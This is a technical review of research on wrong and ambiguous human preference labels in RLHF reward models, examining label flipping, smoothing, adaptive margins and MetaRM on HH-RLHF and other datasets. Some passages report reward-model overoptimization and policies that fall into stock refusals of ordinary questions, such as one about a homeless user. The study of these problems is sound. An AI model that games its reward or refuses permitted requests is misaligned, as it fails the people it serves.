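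The researchers also trained reward models on growing subsets of the data. When they added the weakest pairs first, they needed a lot of good data to make up for the bad. Accuracy didn't decline during training when they added the strongest pairs first, as long as the subset contained no incorrect pairs.

These results show that the lowest fifth of the labels contradicts the main pattern in the data, but not that those labels are wrong, because the models' own scores determined the grouping. Suppose every label is right, but the models overrate long answers. The lowest tenth would then be full of pairs where the shorter answer was better. A new model trained only on these pairs would learn to prefer shorter answers, and it would fail on a validation set where the longer answer usually wins.

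### What other models and annotators found

Ten models trained on the same data can also share its faults. If most annotators prefer a confident answer to an honest "I don't know", all ten models will learn that preference, and the labels of the few who chose honesty will get negative scores. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that an assertive tone does skew how many factual errors annotators see in a text. Part II's measure would miss labels distorted this way, because they would get positive scores.

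*How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) avoided some of this by using eight reward models from a public ranking instead of training new ones on HH-RLHF alone. On 7.1% of the pairs, none of the eight models agreed with the label, and on another 18.7%, only one to three did. The total, 25.8%, is close to Part II's figure, but the two studies may have flagged different pairs. Disagreement was much more common on harmlessness (39%) than on helpfulness (21%).

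Yeh and colleagues then had three annotators look again at 160 pairs, 40 from each level of agreement. The annotators could also answer that both responses were good or both were bad. Where the annotators and all eight models disagreed with the original label, the researchers attributed 64% of the cases to plain mistakes. In one, a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the chosen response suggested asking the dog, while the rejected one suggested a bed and toys.

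The other 36% had less clear-cut causes, such as subjective questions, different standards, or two bad responses. If the 64% holds across the whole 7.1%, plain mistakes in this group would make up no more than about 4.5% of the dataset, far below 25%. This estimate is rough because it is based on at most 40 pairs, and the 18.7% with low agreement must contain some mistakes too.

Many of the harmlessness pairs had no good answer. If both responses explain how to cheat in an exam, an annotator who has to pick one may as well choose at random, and the label carries no information whichever one they pick.

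Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, found a similar problem in HelpSteer2, a newer dataset. They read 50 pairs whose labels were flagged as wrong by a majority of six reward models. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions without any product data. Some of the flagged labels were correct. Yeh and Li point out that nobody has true labels for preference data, so researchers can't count how many correct labels such a method flags.

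### When people want different things

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes between noise, which comes from inattention or unclear instructions, and signal, which comes from people's beliefs and experiences. An extra check can remove noise, but anyone who removes signal is deciding whose preference counts.

Disagreement between annotators often seems to reflect real differences in preference rather than error. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses. Annotators disagreed about which response was better, beyond slight preferences, on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. Matters such as length, complexity or a vague prompt influenced over 75% of the disagreements. For example, when a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace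 makes a better gift, one model gave a 356-word list of factors and another gave a 53-word answer, and an annotator could choose either without making a mistake.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a reward model's score gap reveals which pairs annotators disagreed on, which bears directly on Part II's "ambiguous" category. They treated a small gap as a sign of disagreement and measured how often a disputed pair had a smaller gap than an undisputed one. A standard Bradley-Terry reward model got 46% on MultiPref and 48% on HelpSteer2, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. It often scored one response much higher than the other even though people were divided.

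Averaging ten models might do better, but Part II's standard deviation measures how much the order of training changes a score, not how much people differ. HH-RLHF also has only one label per pair, so it doesn't show whether a second annotator would have chosen differently.

A reward model trained on several labels per pair can learn the spread of opinion as well as the average. Zhang and colleagues trained one to predict a mean and a variance for each response. A joke that half the readers love and half hate can have the same mean as a bland answer but a larger variance. This model detected disputed pairs 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, and it predicted preferences as accurately as the standard model. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues also object to treating disputed and unanimous pairs alike, because it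 makes models overfit to inconsistent labels.

### Is a large gap better, whatever its sign?

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, used a simpler measure. They trained one reward model on HH-RLHF and took the absolute value of its score gap:

$$\text{PD}_i = \big|r(x_i, y_1) - r(x_i, y_2)\big|$$

Part II's study-advice pair would score 5.86 and stay in the training set despite its wrong label. This filter removes close pairs, so it tests the value of ambiguous data more than the harm from wrong labels.

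GPT-4 judged 512 of the pairs 12 times each. In the fifth with the smallest gaps, its 12 verdicts were identical on fewer than 40% of pairs, and it agreed with the original labels less than half the time. In the fifth with the largest gaps, its verdicts were identical on more than half of the pairs, and it agreed with 83% of the labels. The other 17% may include wrong labels that the filter keeps.

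Lin and colleagues then trained reward models on the pairs with the largest gaps and used them for PPO. GPT-4 compared the resulting policies with the preferred responses in the dataset, on 512 test samples:

| Base model | SFT model | PPO, all pairs | PPO, best random subset | PPO, best subset by gap | Share kept by gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 44% | 65% | 62% | 70% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 53% | 80% | 80% | 90% | 60% |
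| Mistral 7B | 47% | 64% | 69% | 75% | 50% |

The best share of data to keep was apparently chosen using the same test results, which inflates the results for both kinds of subset, but filtering by gap still beat random selection on all three models. Keeping too little data generally made the results worse. Lin and colleagues suspect that the remaining preferences were too uniform and taught the reward model an oversimplified idea of quality.

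Reward models trained on filtered data led to better policies, but they were about as accurate on the test labels as the others. They did score higher on "calibrated accuracy", which is the average probability a model assigns to its own predictions being right. That probability is computed from the gaps between the model's scores, so the metric can rise just because the gaps get larger.

The theory behind the filter is weaker than the experiments. A single label treats a pair that people would split 60 to 40 as if everyone agreed. To estimate such a split to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes up to 97 annotators per pair. Lin and colleagues compare the usual loss with the loss that the true split would give. If the reward model's gap d is correct and not negative, the two differ by

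$$\frac{d}{1+e^{d}}$$

"Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II: Reward Modeling" concludes that a larger gap d always brings the two losses closer together. But the difference between the losses is zero at d = 0, rises to 0.28 at about d = 1.3, and only then falls. The error arises because the derivation averages the probability and the gap separately, although one determines the other. The derivation therefore doesn't explain why removing the pairs with the smallest gaps should help.

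### Error rates in other datasets

Estimates for other datasets vary widely. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used Cleanlab, a program that flags suspicious labels, on five datasets. It flagged 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP.

Pan and colleagues checked single responses instead of pairs, so their 39% doesn't mean that Part II underestimated the problem. A good response that lost to an even better one is labeled "rejected", and that label looks wrong when the response is checked alone. This probably inflates the figures for HH-RLHF and SHP, which both consist of comparisons. HH-RLHF may well be noisier than the datasets with low figures, but these figures can't show by how much.

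## Do corrected labels and margins give better reward models and steadier PPO?

In Part II, Wang and colleagues used a vote among reward models to flag suspicious labels, then tried swapping those labels, softening them, and requiring a larger score gap on pairs with a strong preference. PPO ran more steadily with reward models trained on swapped or softened labels, and the resulting policies were clearly more harmless but hardly more helpful. The evidence that the reward models became more accurate is weaker than it appears from the validation curves.

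### Swapping or softening a label

Label flipping swaps the chosen and rejected responses and then trains on the pair as usual. Label smoothing keeps the label but treats it as less than certain. If d is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, the smoothed loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -(1-\alpha)\ln\sigma(d) - \alpha\ln\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)$$

With an ordinary hard label (α = 0), the loss keeps falling as d grows, so training pushes the scores apart without limit. With α = 0.1, the loss is lowest where σ(d) = 0.9, which is a gap of ln 9, or about 2.2. The table gives the strength of the push toward a larger gap:

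| Current gap d | Hard label | Smoothed, α = 0.1 | Flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.78 | −0.12 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.02 | −0.88 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −0.08 | −0.98 |

A wrong label on a pair that the model would otherwise rank correctly belongs in the first row. Light smoothing barely weakens the training signal toward the wrong answer and mostly limits how confident the model becomes in it. Flipping the label reverses that signal.

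Flipping a label does harm if the label was right. If GPT-4's judgments are correct, and its agreement with the labels rises evenly from 16.4% at the lowest preference strengths to 54.4% near zero, flipping the lowest tenth of the data would make about 76% of those labels correct. On the same assumptions, flipping pairs near zero would do slightly more harm than good, because 54.4% of their labels would already be correct.

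Wang and colleagues flipped the labels in the lowest two tenths of the data and trained a new reward model on each tenth. Accuracy rose well above guessing, which they took as further confirmation that the original labels were wrong. The result adds little to their earlier finding that models trained on the original labels did worse than guessing, because swapping every label in a training set is equivalent to reversing the sign of every score. A model that would have ranked 36% of the validation pairs correctly should now rank about 64% correctly.

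### Where the margin goes

An adaptive margin requires a larger gap on pairs with a greater preference strength μ̂, the average gap across the ten voting models:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln\sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}}) - \hat\mu\big)$$

The push on a pair is now σ(μ̂ − d). When the gap d is 1, the push is 0.27 without a margin, 0.73 with a margin of 2, and 0.05 with a margin of −2. Training therefore gives more weight to pairs with strong preferences and less to pairs whose labels the vote contradicts.

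Part II prints the formula differently, with the margin outside the sigmoid and the logarithm. There it would only add a constant to the loss, leaving the gradient unchanged, so the margin would have no effect on training. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) print the formula the same way in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, a conference paper from the same group. But they also write that larger margins drive the two scores further apart, which requires the margin to be inside the sigmoid.

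The group very probably put the margin inside the sigmoid, as Meta's Llama 2 report does. The group credits the idea to that report. Its results also suggest this placement, because the margin alone made a large difference on one of its tasks. The instructions in *MOSS-RLHF* name the script for training reward models but don't give the loss. Anyone who implements the printed formula will get the ordinary loss.

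Even inside the sigmoid, a margin only delays the learning of wrong labels. The pair about studying for a test, where the annotator rejected the sensible advice, has a preference strength of −5.86. When the reward gap is zero, the margin cuts the gradient on this pair from 0.5 to 0.003. But with a hard label, the gradient never reaches zero at any gap, so long training can still teach the model to prefer the wrong answer.

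Smoothing combined with a margin can actually reverse the label. If the margin goes into both logarithms of the smoothed loss and α is 0.1, the best gap is μ̂ + 2.2. For the study pair that is −3.7, so the model learns to prefer the sensible advice. For a pair with a strength of −1 it is 1.2, and the annotator's choice stands. (Part II gives neither the combined formula nor its value of α.)

### Copying the vote

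The conference paper merges smoothing and margins into one method, label smoothing using adaptive margin (LSAM). It uses the vote itself as the target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LSAM}} = -\sigma(\hat\mu)\ln\sigma(d) - \big(1-\sigma(\hat\mu)\big)\ln\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)$$

The loss is lowest when d equals μ̂. The study pair, for example, gets a target of 0.3%.

The annotator's label has no direct effect on this loss, because swapping the two responses changes the sign of both μ̂ and d and leaves the loss unchanged. The labels affect it only through the ten models trained on them, and the new model learns to imitate the average of those models. This can remove random errors, but if all ten models overrate long answers, the new model will too.

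The smoothing values in the conference paper also make sense only if α is the target probability that the chosen response is better. The paper gives α = 0.05 and 0.2 for the weakest tenth of the data and 0.8 for the strongest. As a target probability, 0.05 nearly flips the label and 0.8 softens it moderately. In the ordinary smoothing formula, 0.05 would leave the wrong labels almost at full strength, and 0.8 would reverse the strongest preferences.

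Softening the labels also helped on the strongest tenth of pairs, which an ordinary reward model quickly overfits. With a target of 0.8, the loss can't fall below 0.50, and it rises if the scores move too far apart. The group found that softening improved accuracy early on, although accuracy fell again later. A margin alone helped little on these pairs, and combining it with softening worked best. On ambiguous pairs, where the two responses barely differ, the margin helped slightly and softening hardly at all. On the weakest tenth, softening the labels curbed overfitting to wrong labels, as flipping them did.

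### Three validation sets, two of them in conflict

On the full training set, Wang and colleagues compared the ordinary loss with four alternatives: label flipping, a margin, label flipping plus a margin, and soft labels plus a margin. They measured accuracy on the original validation labels, on GPT-4's labels for the same pairs, and on the pairs where the two agreed.

The ordinary and margin-only models scored highest on the original labels, peaking at around 4,500 steps and then declining. Their accuracy fluctuated a lot on the other two sets. The three models with flipped or softened labels stayed steady on all three sets. Wang and colleagues conclude that the first two models were fitting noise and led on the original labels because they matched annotators' mistakes.

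But GPT-4's labels may be biased toward the other three models. Flipping and softening labels move a reward model toward the consensus of the ten voting reward models, and GPT-4 agreed with that consensus more often than with the annotators on the pairs where the two most strongly disagreed. If GPT-4 and the voting models both favor fuller or more polished answers, the three models would score better on GPT-4's labels without predicting human preferences any better.

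A comparison between the first two validation sets can't settle this. On every pair where GPT-4 and the annotator disagree, a reward model is right by one label and wrong by the other, so each such pair that it gains on one set is a loss on the other. These pairs are also numerous. In the conference paper's plots, accuracy is roughly 70% on each of the first two sets and 81% on the third. If s is the share of pairs with matching labels, then

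$$0.70 + 0.70 = 2 \times 0.81\,s + (1-s)$$

which gives s ≈ 0.65. On the other 35%, the reward model sides with GPT-4 about half the time.

The third set is more useful because both labels agree there. According to the conference paper, the ordinary model's accuracy fell after its peak on this set too, which a bias of GPT-4's can't easily explain. That supports the claim of overfitting. But the decline starts at about the time the model begins to see the same pairs again, since the training set has about 153,000 pairs and, at 32 pairs per step, the first pass ends after about 4,800 steps. Stopping after one pass would avoid most of the decline.

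To keep the comparison fair, the group took every reward model for PPO from the end of the first pass. The later decline therefore can't explain why PPO went better with some reward models than with others.

### PPO without a KL penalty

Wang and colleagues removed the KL penalty from these PPO runs to make differences between the reward models visible. Late in training, the policy's KL divergence from the reference model rose rapidly and erratically with the ordinary and margin-only reward models, but linearly with the other three. Perplexity also fluctuated late in training with the first two reward models and stayed fairly steady with the others.

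The fluctuations in perplexity were tiny in absolute terms. The conference paper plots similar runs on a scale from about 1.008 to 1.016, which means the policy gives each token it writes a probability of around 99%. The paper's KL scale ends at 0.30, but it isn't labeled as per token or per response. A KL of 0.30 per token would add up to 54 over a 180-token answer, which is a large shift, while 0.30 for the whole response would mean the policy had hardly moved.

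A faster rise in KL divergence isn't necessarily a fault either, since Gao and colleagues saw roughly quadratic growth in their runs without a KL penalty. The erratic changes are better evidence of trouble than the fast rise.

The published sample answers suggest that something went wrong with the ordinary reward model. When a homeless user wrote about wanting to live in a Walmart, the policy trained with it replied that it was an artificial intelligence and could not provide any information. It opened similarly when asked whether it is legal to put nails into a bat in Florida. The policy trained with soft labels and a margin told the first user that staying in a store without permission was a bad idea and suggested local organizations that help people find shelter. Stock refusals are what we would expect if the first policy had fallen into a fixed pattern, but two examples aren't enough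 to establish that it had.

### More harmless, hardly more helpful

In Part II, GPT-4 judged the policies on 100 randomly chosen helpfulness prompts and 100 aggressive prompts from Anthropic's red-teaming data, which people wrote to provoke harmful answers. The improvement over ordinary RLHF was clear on harmlessness and smaller on helpfulness. The conference paper gives numbers for similar methods, again with 100 prompts per test. It adds Reddit summaries and Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult open-ended questions:

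| Change to reward model training | Harmlessness: wins–losses against ordinary RLHF | Helpfulness: wins–losses | Reddit summaries: wins–losses | Arena-Hard score | Average tokens on Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary RLHF) | | | | 50.0 | 338 |
| Margin | 22–6 | 21–21 | 65–25 | 53.8 | 356 |
| Flipping | 66–10 | 20–20 | 53–42 | 55.2 | 364 |
| Flipping, then margin | 59–6 | 28–16 | 67–25 | 52.0 | 366 |
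| LSAM | 69–7 | 24–16 | 64–28 | 55.3 | 386 |

The harmlessness gains from flipping and LSAM are far too large to be chance. On helpfulness, flipping brought no gain, and LSAM's 8-point lead has a standard error of about 6 points. The group suggests that wrong labels are concentrated in the harmlessness data. Yeh and colleagues later found evidence that supports this. Their eight reward models ranked responses contrary to the label almost twice as often on harmlessness pairs as on helpfulness pairs.

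On summaries the pattern reverses. The margin gives a large gain, but the gain from flipping could be due to chance. The group attributes this to cleaner data. The vote contradicted about 15% of the summary labels, compared with 25% in HH-RLHF, so flipping had fewer labels to correct.

Flipping labels and then adding a margin did worse on Arena-Hard than flipping alone, so the gains from the remedies don't simply add up. All four methods produced longer answers than ordinary RLHF, and LSAM, which scored highest, produced the longest. The table therefore doesn't show how much of the gain on Arena-Hard came from content rather than length.

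A bigger problem for the harmlessness result is that ordinary RLHF also ran without a KL penalty. Few teams would train that way with a reward model they knew to be noisy. The comparison shows that cleaner labels help when there is no penalty, but not that they work better than the old labels with one.

### Is the penalty still critical?

Wang and colleagues present the steady runs as qualifying their own Part I, which stressed the penalty's importance for stability. The qualification is fair, because in these runs a change to the reward model's training data had the kind of effect that Part I credited to the penalty.

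In the summarization runs, KL divergence and perplexity fluctuated very little without a penalty, even with the ordinary reward model. The group attributes this to the simplicity of the task. Steady training on this task therefore required neither cleaner labels nor a penalty, at least over the roughly 1,500 steps plotted.

Still, the runs in Part II lasted 2,000 iterations, compared with 10,000 steps in Part I's main demonstration of PPO-max. A steadily rising KL divergence can keep growing without limit, so a policy that looks stable at 2,000 iterations may become unstable later. Part II also used Llama 2 and English data, while Part I made most of its comparisons in Chinese. A direct test would be to train the same policy with clean and noisy reward models, each with and without the penalty, and have people rate the answers. Wang and colleagues list the "incomplete and less rigorous evaluation"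 of their models as a limitation.

### Later ways to handle unreliable labels

The vote takes a lot of compute because it requires training ten reward models before the one that PPO will use. The Fudan group points out that each dataset needs this only once, and that training small add-on modules instead of whole models would take less compute. Anyone using HH-RLHF can also download the preference strengths that the group released.

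*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) replaces the vote with an estimate, made during training, of the probability that each pair's label is wrong. A small logistic regression predicts this probability from length, perplexity and the model's own score gap. Early in training, the method fits the regression first, using what the language model has already learned, and then alternates between updating the regression and the language model. The method builds on DPO, so it doesn't need a separate reward model.

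Part II gives the largest margins to pairs that the voting models already separate easily, but other papers set margins differently. *APLOT* (2025) uses margins to focus training on harder pairs, based on how similar the two responses are in meaning and how far apart the model scores them. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) asks annotators which of two preferences is stronger, so its margins come from people rather than reward models.

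That study also includes a control that Part II lacks. The researchers flipped half of the annotators' strength comparisons at random, which removes all the information in them. Win rates fell, as expected if the margins were useful. But one variant's accuracy on familiar data did not fall, and the researchers suspect that the random margins reduced overfitting. Reduced overfitting could also explain part of Part II's accuracy gains from margins, and training with shuffled margins would show how much.

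Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, address overconfident scores instead of wrong labels. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so both scores can rise together without penalty. Part II's appendix describes this as reward inflation, in which the scores grew with longer training but the gap between chosen and rejected responses hardly changed. Hong and colleagues add a term to the loss that keeps the sum of the scores in each batch close to zero, which also discourages extreme scores.

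With high-quality data, Hong and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter reward models beat the best others of that size by more than 5% on difficult preference tests. In RLOO training, a policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose by 7% while its answers became 40% shorter. The shorter answers make this gain more convincing than LSAM's on Arena-Hard. They compared their method with the plain Bradley-Terry loss, so we can't tell from this result whether it works better than flipping or adaptive margins.

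SelectiveRM, the method that Pan and colleagues presented in 2026, discards suspicious labels instead of correcting them. It works with single responses labeled good or bad. For each label r_i, it calculates the cost of matching it to the model's prediction r̂_j for any response j in the batch:

$$C_{ij} = \lVert z_i - z_j \rVert^2 + \ell(r_i, \hat r_j)$$

Here z is a vector that represents a response's meaning, and ℓ measures how far the label is from the prediction. A label matches well if the model gives similar responses a rating close to that label. SelectiveRM finds the best overall matching for only part of the data, for example 80% if about 20% of the labels seem wrong, and trains on that part. It will usually leave out a "good" label on a response whose close neighbors all have low predicted ratings.

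Pan and colleagues tested this by flipping labels in three relatively clean datasets. At their main setting of 20% flipped labels, the mean squared errors on untouched test data were:

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
| NLS, a variant of label smoothing | 0.073 | 0.111 | 0.074 |
| ILDE, the best earlier method | 0.066 | 0.108 | 0.062 |
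| SelectiveRM | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 |

Most of the gain comes from leaving out suspicious labels, which reduced the error on HelpSteer to 0.065 even without the comparison of meanings. The effect on finished policies was smaller. After 20 steps of GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B gave safe answers to 74.5% of the prompts in HarmBench, a safety benchmark, compared with 72.7% after ordinary reward training.

The comparison includes 15 earlier methods, but not Part II's vote, either with flipping or with margins. NLS is the closest, but it doesn't adjust the smoothing to a vote on each pair. All 15 beat ordinary training. This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, who found traditional methods for noisy labels poorly suited to preferences because those methods ignore differences between examples. But Pan and colleagues flipped labels at set rates, the kind of error that many traditional methods assume.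 *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) also tests its method on randomly flipped pairs.

Flipping labels at random makes it easy to check whether a method finds the wrong ones, but it also makes them easier to find than the wrong labels in HH-RLHF. A tired annotator's random mistake stands out from the rest of the data, but a bias that most annotators share does not, so all of these methods may keep the labels it distorts. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that SelectiveRM could fail on errors that resemble a systematic preference.

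## Can a reward model keep up as the policy changes?

Even correct labels cover only responses that people compared before PPO began, and the policy writes new kinds of text as it trains. With HH-RLHF, the mismatch exists from the start because the responses came from Anthropic's models. In Part II, Wang and colleagues try two remedies that need no new human labels. One adds a loss that separates the reward model's internal features, and the other, MetaRM, retrains the reward model between rounds of PPO. Answers improved over three or four rounds with MetaRM, but the experiments don't establish that its special update caused the improvement.

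### Why do the scores bunch together?

Fudan researchers describe MetaRM in a dedicated preprint, *MetaRM* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024), and test it further in a conference paper, *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning* (2025). At different points in PPO, they sampled two responses to each of 1,000 prompts and calculated the difference between their reward scores. The variance of these differences shrank during training, and after PPO most of them were close to zero. Dou and colleagues conclude that the reward model can no longer distinguish between the policy's responses.

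But the responses may simply have become more alike. The conference paper also measures how similar the models' answers are in wording and meaning, on a scale where higher numbers mean less variety. On harmlessness prompts, the SFT model scored 0.07 and the vanilla PPO model 0.47. If a policy gives two nearly identical refusals, a good reward model should score them almost the same.

To settle whether the reward model keeps up, people could compare pairs of the trained policy's responses and check how often the reward model agrees with their choices. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues that, in general, overoptimization is hard to detect during training without labeled validation data covering the kinds of responses the policy is producing.

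### Separating the features

A reward model turns each response into a vector of internal features, and its last layer turns that vector into a score. When Wang and colleagues plotted the vectors, those of chosen and rejected responses overlapped heavily. They added a contrastive loss, which trains a model to place matching inputs close together and different ones further apart:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{rm}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cl}}$$

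They tried two versions. In SimCSE, the trainer runs the same response through the reward model twice. Dropout switches off a random 5% or so of the network's units each time, so the two vectors h and h′ differ slightly. The loss for response i is

$$\ell_i = -\log\frac{e^{\,\text{sim}(h_i,\,h'_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\,\text{sim}(h_i,\,h'_j)/\tau}}$$

where sim is the cosine similarity and τ sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences. The loss falls when the two copies of a response resemble each other more than they resemble the rest of the batch. SwAV sorts the vectors into clusters around learned center points and trains the model to predict one copy's cluster from the other copy. Both methods can work on the responses themselves or on the difference between the chosen and the rejected response's vectors.

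Adding contrastive learning to the reward model brought modest gains. Without a KL penalty, the reward was steadier during PPO, and GPT-4 rated the resulting answers slightly higher than those from a policy trained with the ordinary reward model. Applying SimCSE to the responses themselves worked best overall.

That version of SimCSE never uses the human label, so it pushes two equally good responses apart just as it would a good and a bad one. When applied to differences, SimCSE also pushes apart the chosen-minus-rejected vectors of separate pairs, although all of them should point toward higher scores. Part of the gain may also come from other training changes, because the contrastive reward models used batches of 16 instead of 32, which doubles the number of updates in one pass, and applied the ordinary preference loss to the dropout copies as well. Since the contrastive loss uses only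 the original preference data, it gives the reward model no information about the text a later policy generates.

### How MetaRM works

MetaRM does use the later policy's text. After a round of PPO, the current policy writes several responses to each prompt, five in the conference paper. (For the first round, the SFT model writes them.) Each training step of the reward model then has four parts:

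1. Score the new responses and compute how far apart the scores for each prompt are.
2. Take a trial step that changes the reward model's weights θ so that these scores spread further apart.
3. With the trial weights θ′, compute the gradient of the ordinary preference loss on a batch of the old human-labeled pairs.
4. Apply that gradient to the original weights θ and discard the trial weights.

For k responses s₁ to s_k, the measure of spread is

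$$J = \frac{2}{k^2}\sum_{i<j}\sigma\big(|r(x,s_i)-r(x,s_j)|\big)$$

With five responses, J is 0.4 when all the scores are equal and approaches 0.8 as they move far apart. The two updates are

$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\,\nabla J(\theta), \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \alpha\,\nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta')$$

Here η is the size of the trial step and α the ordinary learning rate, both 5 × 10⁻⁶ in the conference paper.

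J increases when the reward model widens any existing gap between two responses' scores. If the reward model scores an invented biography 2.0 and an accurate one 1.8, widening that gap increases J. All the information about which response is better still comes from the old labels.

### What does the trial step change?

For a small trial step, a first-order expansion gives the gradient that MetaRM applies:

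$$\nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta') \approx \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta) + \eta\, H_{\mathcal{L}}\,\nabla J(\theta)$$

Wang and colleagues describe the update as the gradient of a sum, the preference loss L plus the dot product ∇L · ∇J. Differentiating the dot product gives two terms, H_L∇J and H_J∇L, where H_L and H_J are the matrices of second derivatives of L and J. But the algorithm's update contains only H_L∇J. The derivation keeps H_J∇L because it treats the matrix (I + ηH_J)⁻¹ as a constant, when that matrix cancels the term.

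Part II's wording also has a sign error. It describes the dot product as greater when lowering the loss and spreading the scores require similar changes. Lowering the loss means moving against ∇L, and spreading the scores means moving along ∇J, so the dot product is negative when the two agree. Training minimizes the sum, so it still favors agreement, as the group intended.

Part II's claim that MetaRM learns more from pairs on which the two aims agree is harder to defend. In the simplest case, a reward model whose scores are linear in its weights, MetaRM gives more weight to the pairs that spreading the scores would damage. If the chosen response leads by 1, the preference loss pushes to widen the gap with a strength of 0.27. That strength falls to 0.18 if the trial step widens the gap to 1.5, and rises to 0.38 if the step narrows the gap to 0.5.

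This could still be useful as protection for the old preferences. But in the linear case it doesn't spread the scores. Compared with an ordinary step, the correction changes J by about

$$-\alpha\eta\,(\nabla J)^{\top} H_{\mathcal{L}}\,\nabla J$$

which is never positive, because the preference loss is convex there. A neural network isn't linear, so the question is what MetaRM does in practice.

Dou and colleagues measured more widely spread score differences after MetaRM than with the ordinary reward model, whose differences mostly lay between 0 and 0.2. But they normalized the differences to a scale from 0 to 1. If they normalized each model separately, one extreme difference would push all the others toward zero, and the plots wouldn't be comparable. Accuracy on the old validation pairs was about the same with either method.

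### Results over several rounds

Wang and colleagues compared the policy after each round with the SFT model. Each cell gives the percentages of wins and losses, and the rest were ties:

| Round | Harmlessness: GPT-4 | Harmlessness: people | Helpfulness: GPT-4 | Helpfulness: people | Summaries: GPT-4 | Summaries: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44–12 | 48–20 | 39–9 | 44–17 | 51–38 | 54–30 |
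| 2 | 65–4 | 63–9 | 62–5 | 65–8 | 55–30 | 57–31 |
| 3 | 69–3 | 72–6 | 73–4 | 69–2 | 67–19 | 63–22 |
| 4 | 64–5 | 68–5 | 67–6 | 65–12 | 78–17 | 77–16 |
| 5 | | | | | 72–20 | 69–19 |

Performance peaked in round 3 for dialogue and round 4 for summaries. The gains up to the peak are too large to be chance. The five- or six-point drop afterward could be chance, since each test used 100 prompts, but the win rate as judged by GPT-4 fell by about that much on all three tasks.

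The group then compared the best round for each task with vanilla PPO. GPT-4 preferred the MetaRM policy by 54% to 15% on harmlessness, 65% to 5% on helpfulness and 62% to 31% on summaries. Choosing the round after seeing the results favors MetaRM a little, but not enough to explain leads this large.

Extra training could explain much more of the result. The MetaRM policy had been through three or four rounds of PPO, and the study lacks a control that runs the same number of rounds and retrains the reward model each time without the trial step. Dou and colleagues varied η from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ and found that the average results hardly changed, with 53.7% wins on harmlessness against vanilla PPO. They interpret this as stability, but the results would also hardly change if the trial step did very little. A run with η = 0 would distinguish between these explanations.

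The published details raise smaller doubts. Part II and the two MetaRM papers report the same win rates, shown in the table above, but Part II describes one pass of SFT over 96,000 conversations, while the MetaRM papers describe two passes over 52,000. The printed GPT-4 instructions for judging summaries include "potential harm" as a criterion, which is odd for a summary of a Reddit post. The human ratings, which also covered quality and usefulness, were close to GPT-4's, so the instructions probably didn't distort the results much.

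MetaRM also doesn't solve the problem of when to stop training. In round 4 of the dialogue task, the reward kept growing while the win rate fell, and perplexity rose before dropping slightly. Dou and colleagues acknowledge in the preprint that they still need GPT-4 or people to decide when to stop.

### Prompts from other sources

In another test, the group kept the HH-RLHF labels but took new prompts from Oasst1, a collection of assistant conversations, and from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. The policy answered these prompts, and MetaRM used the answers for its trial steps. The resulting model beat the SFT model by 48% to 11% on helpfulness and 52% to 13% on harmlessness. It beat vanilla PPO by 39% to 18% on helpfulness and 40% to 26% on harmlessness. If this test also used 100 prompts per task, the 14-point lead over vanilla PPO on harmlessness has a standard error of 8 points and could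 be due to chance.

### What fresh labels add

The usual remedy is to collect new human preferences after some amount of policy training. According to *Open Problems*, collecting too often wastes information in the labels, while waiting too long lets the policy reach regions where the reward model is unreliable. Errors also become hard to correct once the policy stops writing varied responses for people to compare.

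*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied this remedy with a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labelers. In each of four rounds, this model labeled pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, a much smaller reward model learned from the labels, and a 410-million-parameter policy trained with PPO. Most settings ran with eight random seeds.

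The small reward model came closer to the large one with every round, but the gains shrank after the third. MetaRM may therefore have peaked at round 3 or 4 for reasons other than its lack of new labels. Some overoptimization remained after four rounds under every setting. In the first round, the true score turned negative once the KL divergence passed about 200, but with repeated labeling it stayed positive.

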